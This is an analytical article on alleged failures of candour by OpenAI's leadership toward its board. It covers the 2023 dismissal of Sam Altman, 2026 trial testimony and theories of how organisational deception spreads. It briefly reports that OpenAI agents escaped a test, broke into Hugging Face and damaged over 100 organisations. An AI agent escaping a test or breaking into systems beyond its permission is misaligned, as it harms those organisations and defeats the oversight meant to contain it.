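# Culture of deception at AI companies: how failures of candour are discovered and documented

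## Candour at an AI company: who must be told what

An organisation has a "culture of deception" when misleading others has become usual, tolerated or rewarded there, beyond one person's lapses. Former directors and executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have said something close to this about its leadership. Tasha McCauley, a former director, told a court in 2026 that the board had doubted whether it could trust the chief executive, Sam Altman, and was hearing that others in the company copied his dishonesty, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Altman rejects the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said at the same trial, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

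Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, but the complaint extends to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reports that current and former staff of both companies published a letter of warning in June 2024. Outsiders find such charges hard to judge, partly because they cannot see inside the companies and partly because people use "deception" to mean several things, some of them innocent.

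### Why outsiders depend on a lab's word

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Once a lab has released a model, anyone can test it against the lab's description. Before release, only the lab and those it gives access can do that, so everyone else relies on the lab's account of what the model can do, which tests it failed and what went wrong during development.

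The same goes for what labs do with AI internally. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), Helen Toner, another former OpenAI director, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in more and more stages of building their next models and report that this speeds up the work. She added that many people inside the companies believe this and many outside doubt it. The doubters have no good way to check, because the evidence is on the companies' own systems.

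Accidents pose a similar problem. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organisations. It was still going through about 50 petabytes of data to determine the full extent, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. A victim may notice its own break-in, but only the company holding the logs can easily count all of them.

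The law requires AI companies to disclose only some information. Inc. Russia reported that the US government still relies on voluntary checks of new models before release, while the Trump administration prepares a first framework for oversight. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish very much.

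### Who has a claim to what

People have a claim to the facts that their duties or decisions depend on, but not to everything a company knows. Candour means giving them those facts without waiting for them to ask exactly the right question, and without leaving them with a false picture.

Directors have the strongest claim to candour. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained why at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board does not run the organisation but oversees the people who do, and that one of its main jobs is to choose the chief executive, judge that person's work and dismiss them if necessary. A chief executive who fails to give the board complete and reliable information is therefore withholding what it needs to judge their work. Schizer was Musk's witness, at $1,500 an hour, and a lawyer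 for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, attacked him for knowing nothing about AI. He answered that he didn't need to know about AI to say what a board is for, which seems right. He had only the assumptions of Musk's lawyers to go by on the separate question of whether OpenAI's executives had behaved as those lawyers alleged.

Employees need to know whether the safety reviews they take part in affect the company's decisions, and what their own contracts say. Contracts became an issue at OpenAI, where exit terms meant that former employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman about these terms.

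Outside evaluators mostly have the rights that their agreement with the lab gives them. A lab that supplies an older version of a model, or leaves out an incident, can get a favourable report even from an evaluator who has done everything properly.

Regulators can demand information that a statute or settlement entitles them to. In 2025, for example, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Investors are protected by an older rule. Under US securities law, a company selling shares must not misstate an important fact or omit one needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. That rule matters more as labs sell shares to the general public, which Anthropic began to do in November 2026.

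The public has the weakest claim to be told. Consumer law bars a company from deceiving its customers, but a company can usually stay silent about a model it has not released. It is fair to ask whether the company should stay silent when the model could harm people who are not its customers, and much of the argument about secrecy at AI companies is about this.

### Five things that people call deception

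An invented case helps distinguish them. A lab runs eight safety tests on a new model. The model fails one by helping a tester plan a break-in to a computer network. The directors are about to decide whether to release the model.

Suppose the chief executive openly refuses to publish the prompts that produced the failure, because criminals could use them. This is *legitimate confidentiality*, since the people he withholds the prompts from have no decision to make that depends on them, and he can state his reason publicly.

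Suppose instead that he tells the product team and the biggest investor about the failed test but leaves it out of the directors' papers. He has said nothing false, but this is *selective disclosure*, which means telling some people a material fact and withholding it from others who also need it for their role.

An executive who tells the directors that a model "passed seven safety tests", when it was given more than seven, has told them a *misleading half-truth*. Each word is accurate, but any normal listener will conclude that there were only seven tests.

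Someone who says that a model passed every test when he knows it did not is telling a *lie*. He has made an *honest mistake* if he believed it had passed because the safety team sent him last month's summary.

A candour failure is a false statement, a misleading half-truth or a withheld fact, where the other person was entitled to the truth. An honest mistake does not count unless the speaker discovers it and keeps quiet, because he is then withholding a fact. An executive who repeatedly asserts things without checking them is harder to classify. He leaves the directors as badly informed as if he had lied, but it would be wrong to call him a liar.

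A test report can prove a statement false, but proving it was a lie rather than an honest mistake also requires evidence of what the speaker knew at the time, such as a message from that week. Selective disclosure is harder to catch because there is no false statement to check against the record. Someone has to compare what two different people were told.

### How OpenAI's directors came to rely on its chief executive

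OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. The research cost more than donors had promised, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole organization. Hetzner (2023) reports in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* that investors had to accept the unusual condition that the founding charter took precedence even if they lost their stake.

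So a board with no duty to maximise profit governed a fast-growing business, and it could dismiss the chief executive. In early November 2023 it had six members. Half of them worked at the company:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist

The other three were independent directors, who held no shares in OpenAI:

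- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, on the board since 2018
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran research, product and safety but had no seat.

An independent director with a job elsewhere does not sit in on launch meetings or read the staff's messages. She knows largely what the company's executives, led by the chief executive, tell her. McCauley testified that the structure needed the leadership to keep the board informed. In a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that Altman had for years made the board's job very difficult by withholding and misrepresenting information. Altman disputes that picture of himself, and the particular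 statements at issue need checking one at a time against the company's records. The board's dependence on him for information is hardly in dispute, and it would have existed under a scrupulously honest chief executive too, because outside directors could go around him only by talking to his subordinates, who had their own jobs to think of.

OpenAI changed its structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and weigh other people's interests alongside those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation initially held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority holding, the Foundation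 controls the business through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace them at any time.

A committee of the Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee, can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that, day to day, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and the chief executive or his delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. In practice, the committee can use its power only if somebody has shown it a reason to halt a release.

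Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The critics call this overlap a structural conflict of interest, while OpenAI says it avoids fragmented governance. The overlap helps candour because directors who serve on both boards see the company's papers at first hand, but it also leaves the Foundation with few people whose only task is to question what those papers contain.

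Anthropic has a different governance structure with some of the same weakness. A trust of five people with no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the board doesn't make that decision, its members have to learn about it from the people who do.

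### Five days in November 2023

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman, and they announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) gave the reason in one sentence, which said a review by the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. The announcement contained no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but kept his job, then resigned within hours.

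The directors then struggled to hold the company together, in part because they would not explain the dismissal. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained it or resigned within 30 minutes. Altman came to the office on Sunday for talks. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, rather than reinstating Altman. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

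By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. In the letter, as published in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they accused the directors of incompetence and of telling executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three or four days earlier and now publicly regretted it. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to save the company, and he confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

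The letter is good evidence of what the staff wanted but poor evidence of whether Altman had been candid with the board, because most of those who signed had no way of knowing what he had told it, and the directors had not disclosed it. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reported an interview in which Altman attributed the support to having gathered people who shared a mission.

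Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. Murati went back to her old post and Brockman returned. The new board promised an independent review, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. When asked three years later, Toner said that of course she would vote the same way again.

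### Main dates

- **2019:** OpenAI, a nonprofit since 2015, creates a for-profit subsidiary.
- **17–22 November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman; he returns and three directors leave.
- **March 2024:** The WilmerHale review ends and Altman rejoins the board.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI's restrictive exit terms for departing staff become public.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.
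- **18 May 2026:** A jury finds that Musk sued OpenAI too late; he plans to appeal, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic becomes a publicly traded company.

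## What the charge of a culture of deception asserts

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they accused one man of failing to be candid with them. McCauley made a wider accusation in sworn pre-trial testimony, recorded on video, and jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched parts of it on 7 May 2026. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she described a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" that had trickled down from Altman to other leaders of the company.

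Other reporters recorded McCauley's words slightly differently. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, and Swift (2026), both writing for legal news services, have "toxic culture of lying". The Mendocino Voice (2026), which carried Bay City News's account, has "toxic culture", with others "copying" the dishonest behaviour. All of them understood her to mean more people than Altman. *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*, by Dupré, reports that Altman told the court he had not heard her testimony. The Californian television station KEYT quoted his answer to the directors' complaints: "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether McCauley was right.

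### A false statement, a pattern and a culture

People who repeat McCauley's phrase often support it with evidence for a narrower claim. The narrowest is that someone made a false statement. For example, Murati, the former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed certain models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. An investigator can check a claim like that by comparing what Altman said with what the lawyers had advised.

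Toner testified that the directors dismissed Altman over what they called "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a fuller answer, which appears in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she listed his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight by the board, complaints from two of his senior managers, and "his manipulation of board processes". Only part of that list concerns deception, since a chief executive can resist oversight openly.

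To prove a pattern, an accuser has to establish several incidents separately, and a long list isn't enough. Sutskever told the directors of dozens of pages of examples, by McCauley's account. But a chief executive makes thousands of statements a year, and anyone who goes through a busy executive's record looking for false ones will probably find some. It helps to look at which way the errors lean. A careless man gets things wrong in ways that hurt him about as often as they help him. If nearly every false statement removed an obstacle for the speaker or put off a row, carelessness is a poor explanation. (Wishful thinking would produce the same lean, which is one reason why messages showing what he knew still matter.)

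The charge of a culture of deception concerns people other than Altman, so proof that he lied many times would not establish it. The evidence would have to show that other managers misled colleagues and that the company tolerated or rewarded it. Examples would be messages in which two managers agree on what to leave out of a board paper, or the promotion of somebody who the company knew had misled a safety reviewer. McCauley's testimony is weak evidence on this point because she was passing on what the board had heard, and neither Business Insider nor Bay City News names anyone who did the copying.

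A company can quickly correct a false statement, and its board can dismiss a chief executive who keeps making false statements. But if deceit has become the usual way of working, dismissing the chief executive may change very little.

### Complaints about haste

Several of OpenAI's best-known critics also blame its culture, but not for deceit. Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024 because he believed the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). California's attorney general, who sued the company in November 2026, alleges that its culture puts growth before safety.

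Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified on the day the jury watched McCauley's deposition. Swift grouped the two together in a summary about doubts over Altman's integrity, but Campbell described a change in priorities. She said OpenAI had been "very research-focused" when she joined and became more of a product company, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

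David Robinson has made this kind of charge at the greatest length. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

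Robinson's argument starts from OpenAI's practice of iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. This method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that the failures were tolerable while the systems were weak but grow in scale as the systems become more capable, and he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wanted frontier labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. While at OpenAI, he never met a colleague who had experience keeping aeroplanes or reactors safe.

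He attributed the problem partly to temperament. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the people in charge had succeeded through "extreme confidence" and that their approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they came up. Staff were also too busy with the next launch to think about large changes. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

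In the passages these outlets quoted, Robinson does not accuse anyone of lying. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was well placed to notice if executives were falsifying them. But his silence is only weak evidence that they weren't, because he was making one argument in 1,270 words and would have left a lot out.

Deception is a separate charge from recklessness, because a company can be open about the risks it takes. OpenAI has declared its policy of iterative deployment, and anyone can object to that policy on its merits without alleging deception. A very cautious company could still lie to its directors regularly. The two charges overlap when executives promise a level of care that they know the company isn't taking. They nearly overlap when over-optimistic managers give assurances that they believe but have not checked.

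### How misleading people becomes ordinary

Academics have offered several explanations of how organisations come to mislead people, which differ mainly in how much initial dishonesty they require.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A seal failed and seven people died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule. Engineers would find damage that the design did not allow for and treat it as a warning. They would analyse it, conclude that the seals still had enough margin, and formally accept the risk. When the shuttle came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the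 standard against which engineers judged the next, slightly worse case.

Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things, without anyone intending to deceive. At NASA, each level of review before a launch received a shorter summary than the level below, so doubts and raw data dropped out on the way up. Specialists could not easily judge one another's work, and the safety staff depended for information on the engineers they were supposed to check. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued in a conference call against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

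The same thing could happen in the invented lab whose model failed one of eight safety tests. The tester writes forty pages about how the model helped to plan a break-in. The head of safety condenses them to two pages, and the directors read a single line, "evaluations complete, one issue under repair". The directors are badly informed, though nobody intended this. It becomes a candour failure when someone notices that the directors have misunderstood and doesn't correct them.

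In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand use "corruption" for any misuse of authority for personal or organisational gain, which covers far more than lying. In their account, corruption starts when someone senior deliberately makes or permits an improper decision. It works, so people repeat it and build it into their routines until they no longer notice they are making a decision. They also develop excuses that let them go on thinking of themselves as decent, and newcomers learn both the practice and the excuses. Some newcomers come to accept the practice because the rewards are good, others because each step is only a little worse than the last, and others because the improper act looks like the least bad way out of a bind. Leaders need not take part, since rewarding results without asking how people got them can be enough. Once all of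 this is in place, the practice may continue indefinitely.

*The Escalation of Deception in Organizations* (2008), by Peter Fleming and Stelios Zyglidopoulos, describes how lying spreads through an organisation. The process begins with a lie that nobody detects. The next lie comes more easily, because the liar now has an excuse and less fear of discovery. The lies then grow more serious, as each has to cover a widening gap between the story and the facts. More people get involved, because a large lie needs helpers to prepare figures, repeat the story or keep quiet. Eventually deception is a feature of the whole organisation, which makes further lies easier still. Fleming and Zyglidopoulos expect this to happen faster in a complex organisation. That seems plausible for a frontier lab, where few people understand enough of the work to notice a contradiction.

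Fleming and Zyglidopoulos drew on companies whose wrongdoing had already come to light. Their model explains how one lie can grow into a culture of deception, but not how often that happens, and most lies told at work probably have little further effect. So one can't infer from these theories and a single false statement that OpenAI has a culture of deception. The theories are more useful for identifying the traces such a culture would leave.

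### A test for the charge

Four questions follow from them:

1. Do people other than the leader mislead others in similar ways?
2. Does the company reward this, or let it pass?
3. Does it continue after the people who began it have left?
4. Do people have stock excuses for it?

To judge how far deception has spread, an investigator has to separate people who deceive from those who pass on what they were told. If Murati had believed what Altman said about the lawyers and repeated it to her staff, she would have spread a falsehood without lying. Structural secrecy can also leave hundreds of people with false beliefs that nobody intended them to have. The investigator therefore needs evidence that other managers knew the truth and withheld it from someone entitled to it.

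Evidence about rewards comes mostly from what happened after a deception came to light: who was promoted, who lost influence, and how managers treated the person who pointed it out. People can keep a leader without approving of his honesty. Murati thought Altman had at times been deceptive with her but still wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). His return in November 2023 is therefore not clear evidence that he was rewarded for the conduct the directors had just condemned. Even so, his subordinates may have concluded that a chief executive can survive an accusation of deception.

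The strongest evidence of a culture of deception is deception that continues after the person who started it has left, because it rules out that one person's influence. This is hard to test at the top of OpenAI, because Altman has been out of the job for only five days since the alleged conduct began. It may be easier to test lower down, for example in a team that kept leaving facts out of its reports after the manager who started the habit had gone.

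Stock excuses are easy to find, and it is easy to overrate them as evidence of a culture of deception. Ashforth and Anand describe several, including appeals to legality, denials that anyone was harmed, and appeals to a higher cause. At a frontier lab, people might say "legal cleared it", "the model was harmless anyway" or "if we slow down, someone less careful will get there first". Any of these may be true. Campbell complained that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, yet she agreed that the model did not pose a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent because she wanted the company to have reliable habits before its models became more powerful. An excuse starts to count as evidence of a culture when people routinely use it to avoid telling someone a fact, without asking whether the excuse applies.

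The essential parts of the test are whether deception is widespread and whether it is rewarded, because the word "culture" adds these two claims to an accusation against one person. If several managers deceive the board and lose their jobs when it finds out, the company has had dishonest managers, but its culture may still be fairly healthy.

### What would count against it

Murati's own explanation was disorder. She objected to Altman telling one person one thing and the next something quite different, but Slashdot quoted her as saying that her concern was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos". If disorder were the whole explanation, contradictory messages would come from all over the company and inconvenience Altman as often as they helped him, and people would correct them once somebody pointed them out. Murati also called him deceptive at times, so she evidently did not think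 disorder explained everything.

Avoidance of conflict is a related explanation, and it better fits what she described. She said Altman habitually told people what they wanted to hear, and both she and Sutskever had complained that his management style was conflict-averse. A former director gave The New Yorker a harsher account, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* summarises as being eager to please yet indifferent to the consequences of deceiving people. Altman answered that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, in a field where things change extremely quickly. The dates of a leader's promises can help test that answer. If he promises the safety team more time in March and withdraws the promise in June, he may well have changed his mind. But if he promised the product team an early launch on the same afternoon in March, he gave one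 of the teams a false assurance. Dislike of conflict would explain why he did so, though the team would still have been misled. This explanation counts against the charge of a culture because it traces the trouble to one man's temperament, but it does much less to rebut the charge of a pattern.

The events of November 2023 were also a struggle for control, and each side had reason to call the other dishonest. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup", The Mendocino Voice reported. Murati wanted Altman to stay, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the charge of deceit was a tactic in that struggle. If it was, the charge should have appeared only after the struggle began, and only from people who wanted him gone. However, Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives Altman's defenders a different reason to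 be wary of her.

Proper confidentiality is the last of these explanations and the easiest to check. A lab that has good reasons to keep certain kinds of facts from the public will also withhold facts of that kind when they are flattering. Confidentiality towards the public also does not explain why directors were not informed.

### Whether one leader's conduct can show a culture

Most of the sworn evidence concerns Altman, and many OpenAI employees probably had little to do with him. A sceptic can therefore reasonably say that his conduct, however bad, is evidence only about him.

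The usual reply is that staff copy what their leaders reward. Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985) that employees learn what a company values mainly from what its leaders pay attention to, whom they promote and how they react in a crisis, and much less from official statements. The effect should be strongest among the executives who deal with the chief executive every day, and McCauley placed the problem among them. Her claim is easier to believe about a dozen senior people than about the whole workforce, and one engineer's experience of working only with honest colleagues would not refute it.

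This reply gives a good reason to expect copying, but no evidence that anyone copied. Subordinates who distrust their boss sometimes keep notes, ask for instructions in writing or complain to his superiors instead. Sutskever and Murati, who both worked closely with Altman, complained about him. If other executives did imitate him, their messages and board papers from those years should show it, and McCauley's testimony gives an investigator a reason to start with the people who reported to Altman.

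## Checking what directors were told against the company's records

To show that Altman's subordinates copied a habit of misleading the board, one would first have to show that he misled it. Six episodes from before his dismissal are public in enough detail to check. In five, the complaint is about what he told directors or left out. In the other, it is about what he told Murati, who was not on the board, and the directors read about it later in Sutskever's memo.

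A director who doubts something the chief executive has said can check it in five steps:

1. Write down the statement, as nearly word for word as possible, with the date and the names of those present.
2. Ask for the document behind it, such as the approval or the test report, rather than a summary.
3. If the statement cites someone ("legal said it was fine"), ask that person.
4. Find out who else knew the facts, and when.
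5. Put the discrepancy to the speaker and write down the answer.

Suppose the chief executive of the invented lab tells his directors on a Tuesday that the model has passed its safety tests. The date matters because a pass on Thursday wouldn't make Tuesday's statement true. The test report shows whether he was wrong, and a message from the head of safety about the failed test would show whether he knew. The director questions the chief executive last, so that he has a definite contradiction to answer, but does have to question him because he may hold a document that nobody else has seen.

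Altman denies the general charge. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him at the trial whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", according to DW. Daily Journal reported that he also told the court he typically tells the truth but has told the occasional lie. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's 2024 interview by saying that the company was disappointed she kept revisiting the matter, and by citing WilmerHale's findings about why the directors had acted. His statement, which Transformer printed in full, did not address her examples, and the directors' motives do not determine whether what they were told was true.

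### Three approvals, one on paper

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in late 2022 that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Ronan Farrow wrote, in a thread quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, that she found out by asking for the documentation, which showed that the most controversial features had not been approved. Farrow investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, but his account and the earlier one, which comes from Keach Hagey's reporting, may both go back to Toner, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

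Of the six episodes, this one is the best suited to a check against records, because Altman gave the board a number and the panel he cited kept papers. But none of these accounts reproduces the papers, and they may be incomplete. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who were blogging from the courtroom, so the panel might have agreed to something in a meeting and never filed the approval.

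The other innocent possibility is that somebody told Altman all three features had passed review. To rule that out, an investigator would need evidence of what he had read or heard before the board meeting, such as a message listing two of the features as still under review. IBTimes UK notes that Altman disputes or does not recall several events in The New Yorker's account, but does not say whether this is one of them. Based on the public evidence, he probably told the board something false, but it is unclear whether he knew it was false.

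In her interview, Toner complained more broadly that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". She did not list the occasions, so the three approvals are the only case that outsiders can examine in any detail.

### The lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo

Murati carried out the third step herself. By her sworn account, Altman told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company in 2021 as general counsel, and found a "misalignment" between what the two men were saying, according to the report carried by TechYes (2026). She made sure the model went through the board anyway. Asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", presumably because of that check.

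Murati's answer is first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her, but second-hand evidence of what the legal department had concluded. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises Hagey's reporting as saying that the head lawyer denied giving that advice. This supports Murati's account, though Hagey may have heard it from Murati. A message between Kwon and Altman from that week would be better evidence than either.

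Reports of her testimony don't name the model, but the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* names GPT-4 Turbo. On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about "the Turbo matter" and whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel. Hagey's reporting and Molo's questions at the trial point to the same model, so the identification is fairly reliable.

Accounts conflict about what happened to GPT-4 Turbo next. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo put it to a witness that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Murati says she had it reviewed. Sutskever, who had heard about the episode from her and never asked Kwon about it, said he didn't know. Murati's version deserves more weight because she was describing her own actions under oath, while Molo was stating what he expected to prove. If she is right, the false statement did not lead to an unreviewed release.

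It may also have been a misunderstanding. A busy executive who hears from a lawyer that a review is "not strictly required" can easily repeat that as permission to skip it. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title. If another lawyer gave the advice, Kwon's denial would not contradict Altman. An investigator could settle that by asking the other lawyers at the company who advised on model releases, since there can't have been many.

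Murati called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had been asking Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", Dupré reported. Thezvi, who is generally harsh about Altman, thinks that skipping the panel for this model was "not crazy" and that the offence was misreporting what the lawyers had said. That seems right, because colleagues can disagree with an executive who argues openly for skipping a review, but they have nothing to argue about if he tells them the lawyers have already settled the matter.

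### The release in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India using GPT-4, before OpenAI had released the model or the deployment safety board had approved it. Warren and Trahan write that Microsoft at first denied this and then reversed itself, after a former OpenAI employee's whistleblowing report and questions from the press.

Nobody had told the directors about a breach in India, so they had no statement to write down. One director learned of it from an employee after a board meeting Altman had attended, according to Windows Central, citing a Wall Street Journal report. The New Yorker identifies the director as McCauley. In the passage, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, the employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach", which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time,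 told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

For an omission, the check has to begin at the fourth step. If Altman knew of the release when he met the directors that day, he withheld a fact they were entitled to. If he learned of it a week later, he had not yet omitted anything, and the meeting to check is the next one. Thezvi says that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, which would mean he knew from the start, whereas the other accounts say only that Microsoft ran it and that the board didn't hear about it. The employee's question shows that people inside OpenAI already regarded it as a breach, so Altman probably knew too, though this is not certain. Because the panel was joint, Microsoft should have its own copies of the correspondence, which an investigator could compare with OpenAI's.

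Reports also differ on which model was involved. The New Yorker calls it an early version of ChatGPT, while Warren and Trahan, Hagey, and Campbell, the former safety researcher who testified about it, all say it was GPT-4. People often use "ChatGPT" loosely for any of OpenAI's language models, so GPT-4 is almost certainly correct. This episode is separate from the one about the lawyers, but Molo's version, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo unreviewed after misreporting the need for a review, seems to blend the two.

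Campbell did not think the test had posed a huge risk. Thezvi thinks it mattered more, arguing that conversations with the Indian chatbot ended up in the data used to train later models and may have permanently influenced them. The directors should have been told either way, because the panel was one of OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Directors who believed it reviewed every GPT-4 release were relying on a process that had already failed once.

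### ChatGPT on Twitter

Toner said in her interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She repeated this under oath, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had seen screenshots and wasn't surprised, because by then she was used to the board not being well informed, but it made her think that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

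Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that "the entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. She was close to Musk and his lawyers represented her, and Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. "Entire" is also hard to take literally, because the board included Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at the company. Still, she and Toner agree that the outside directors had no warning.

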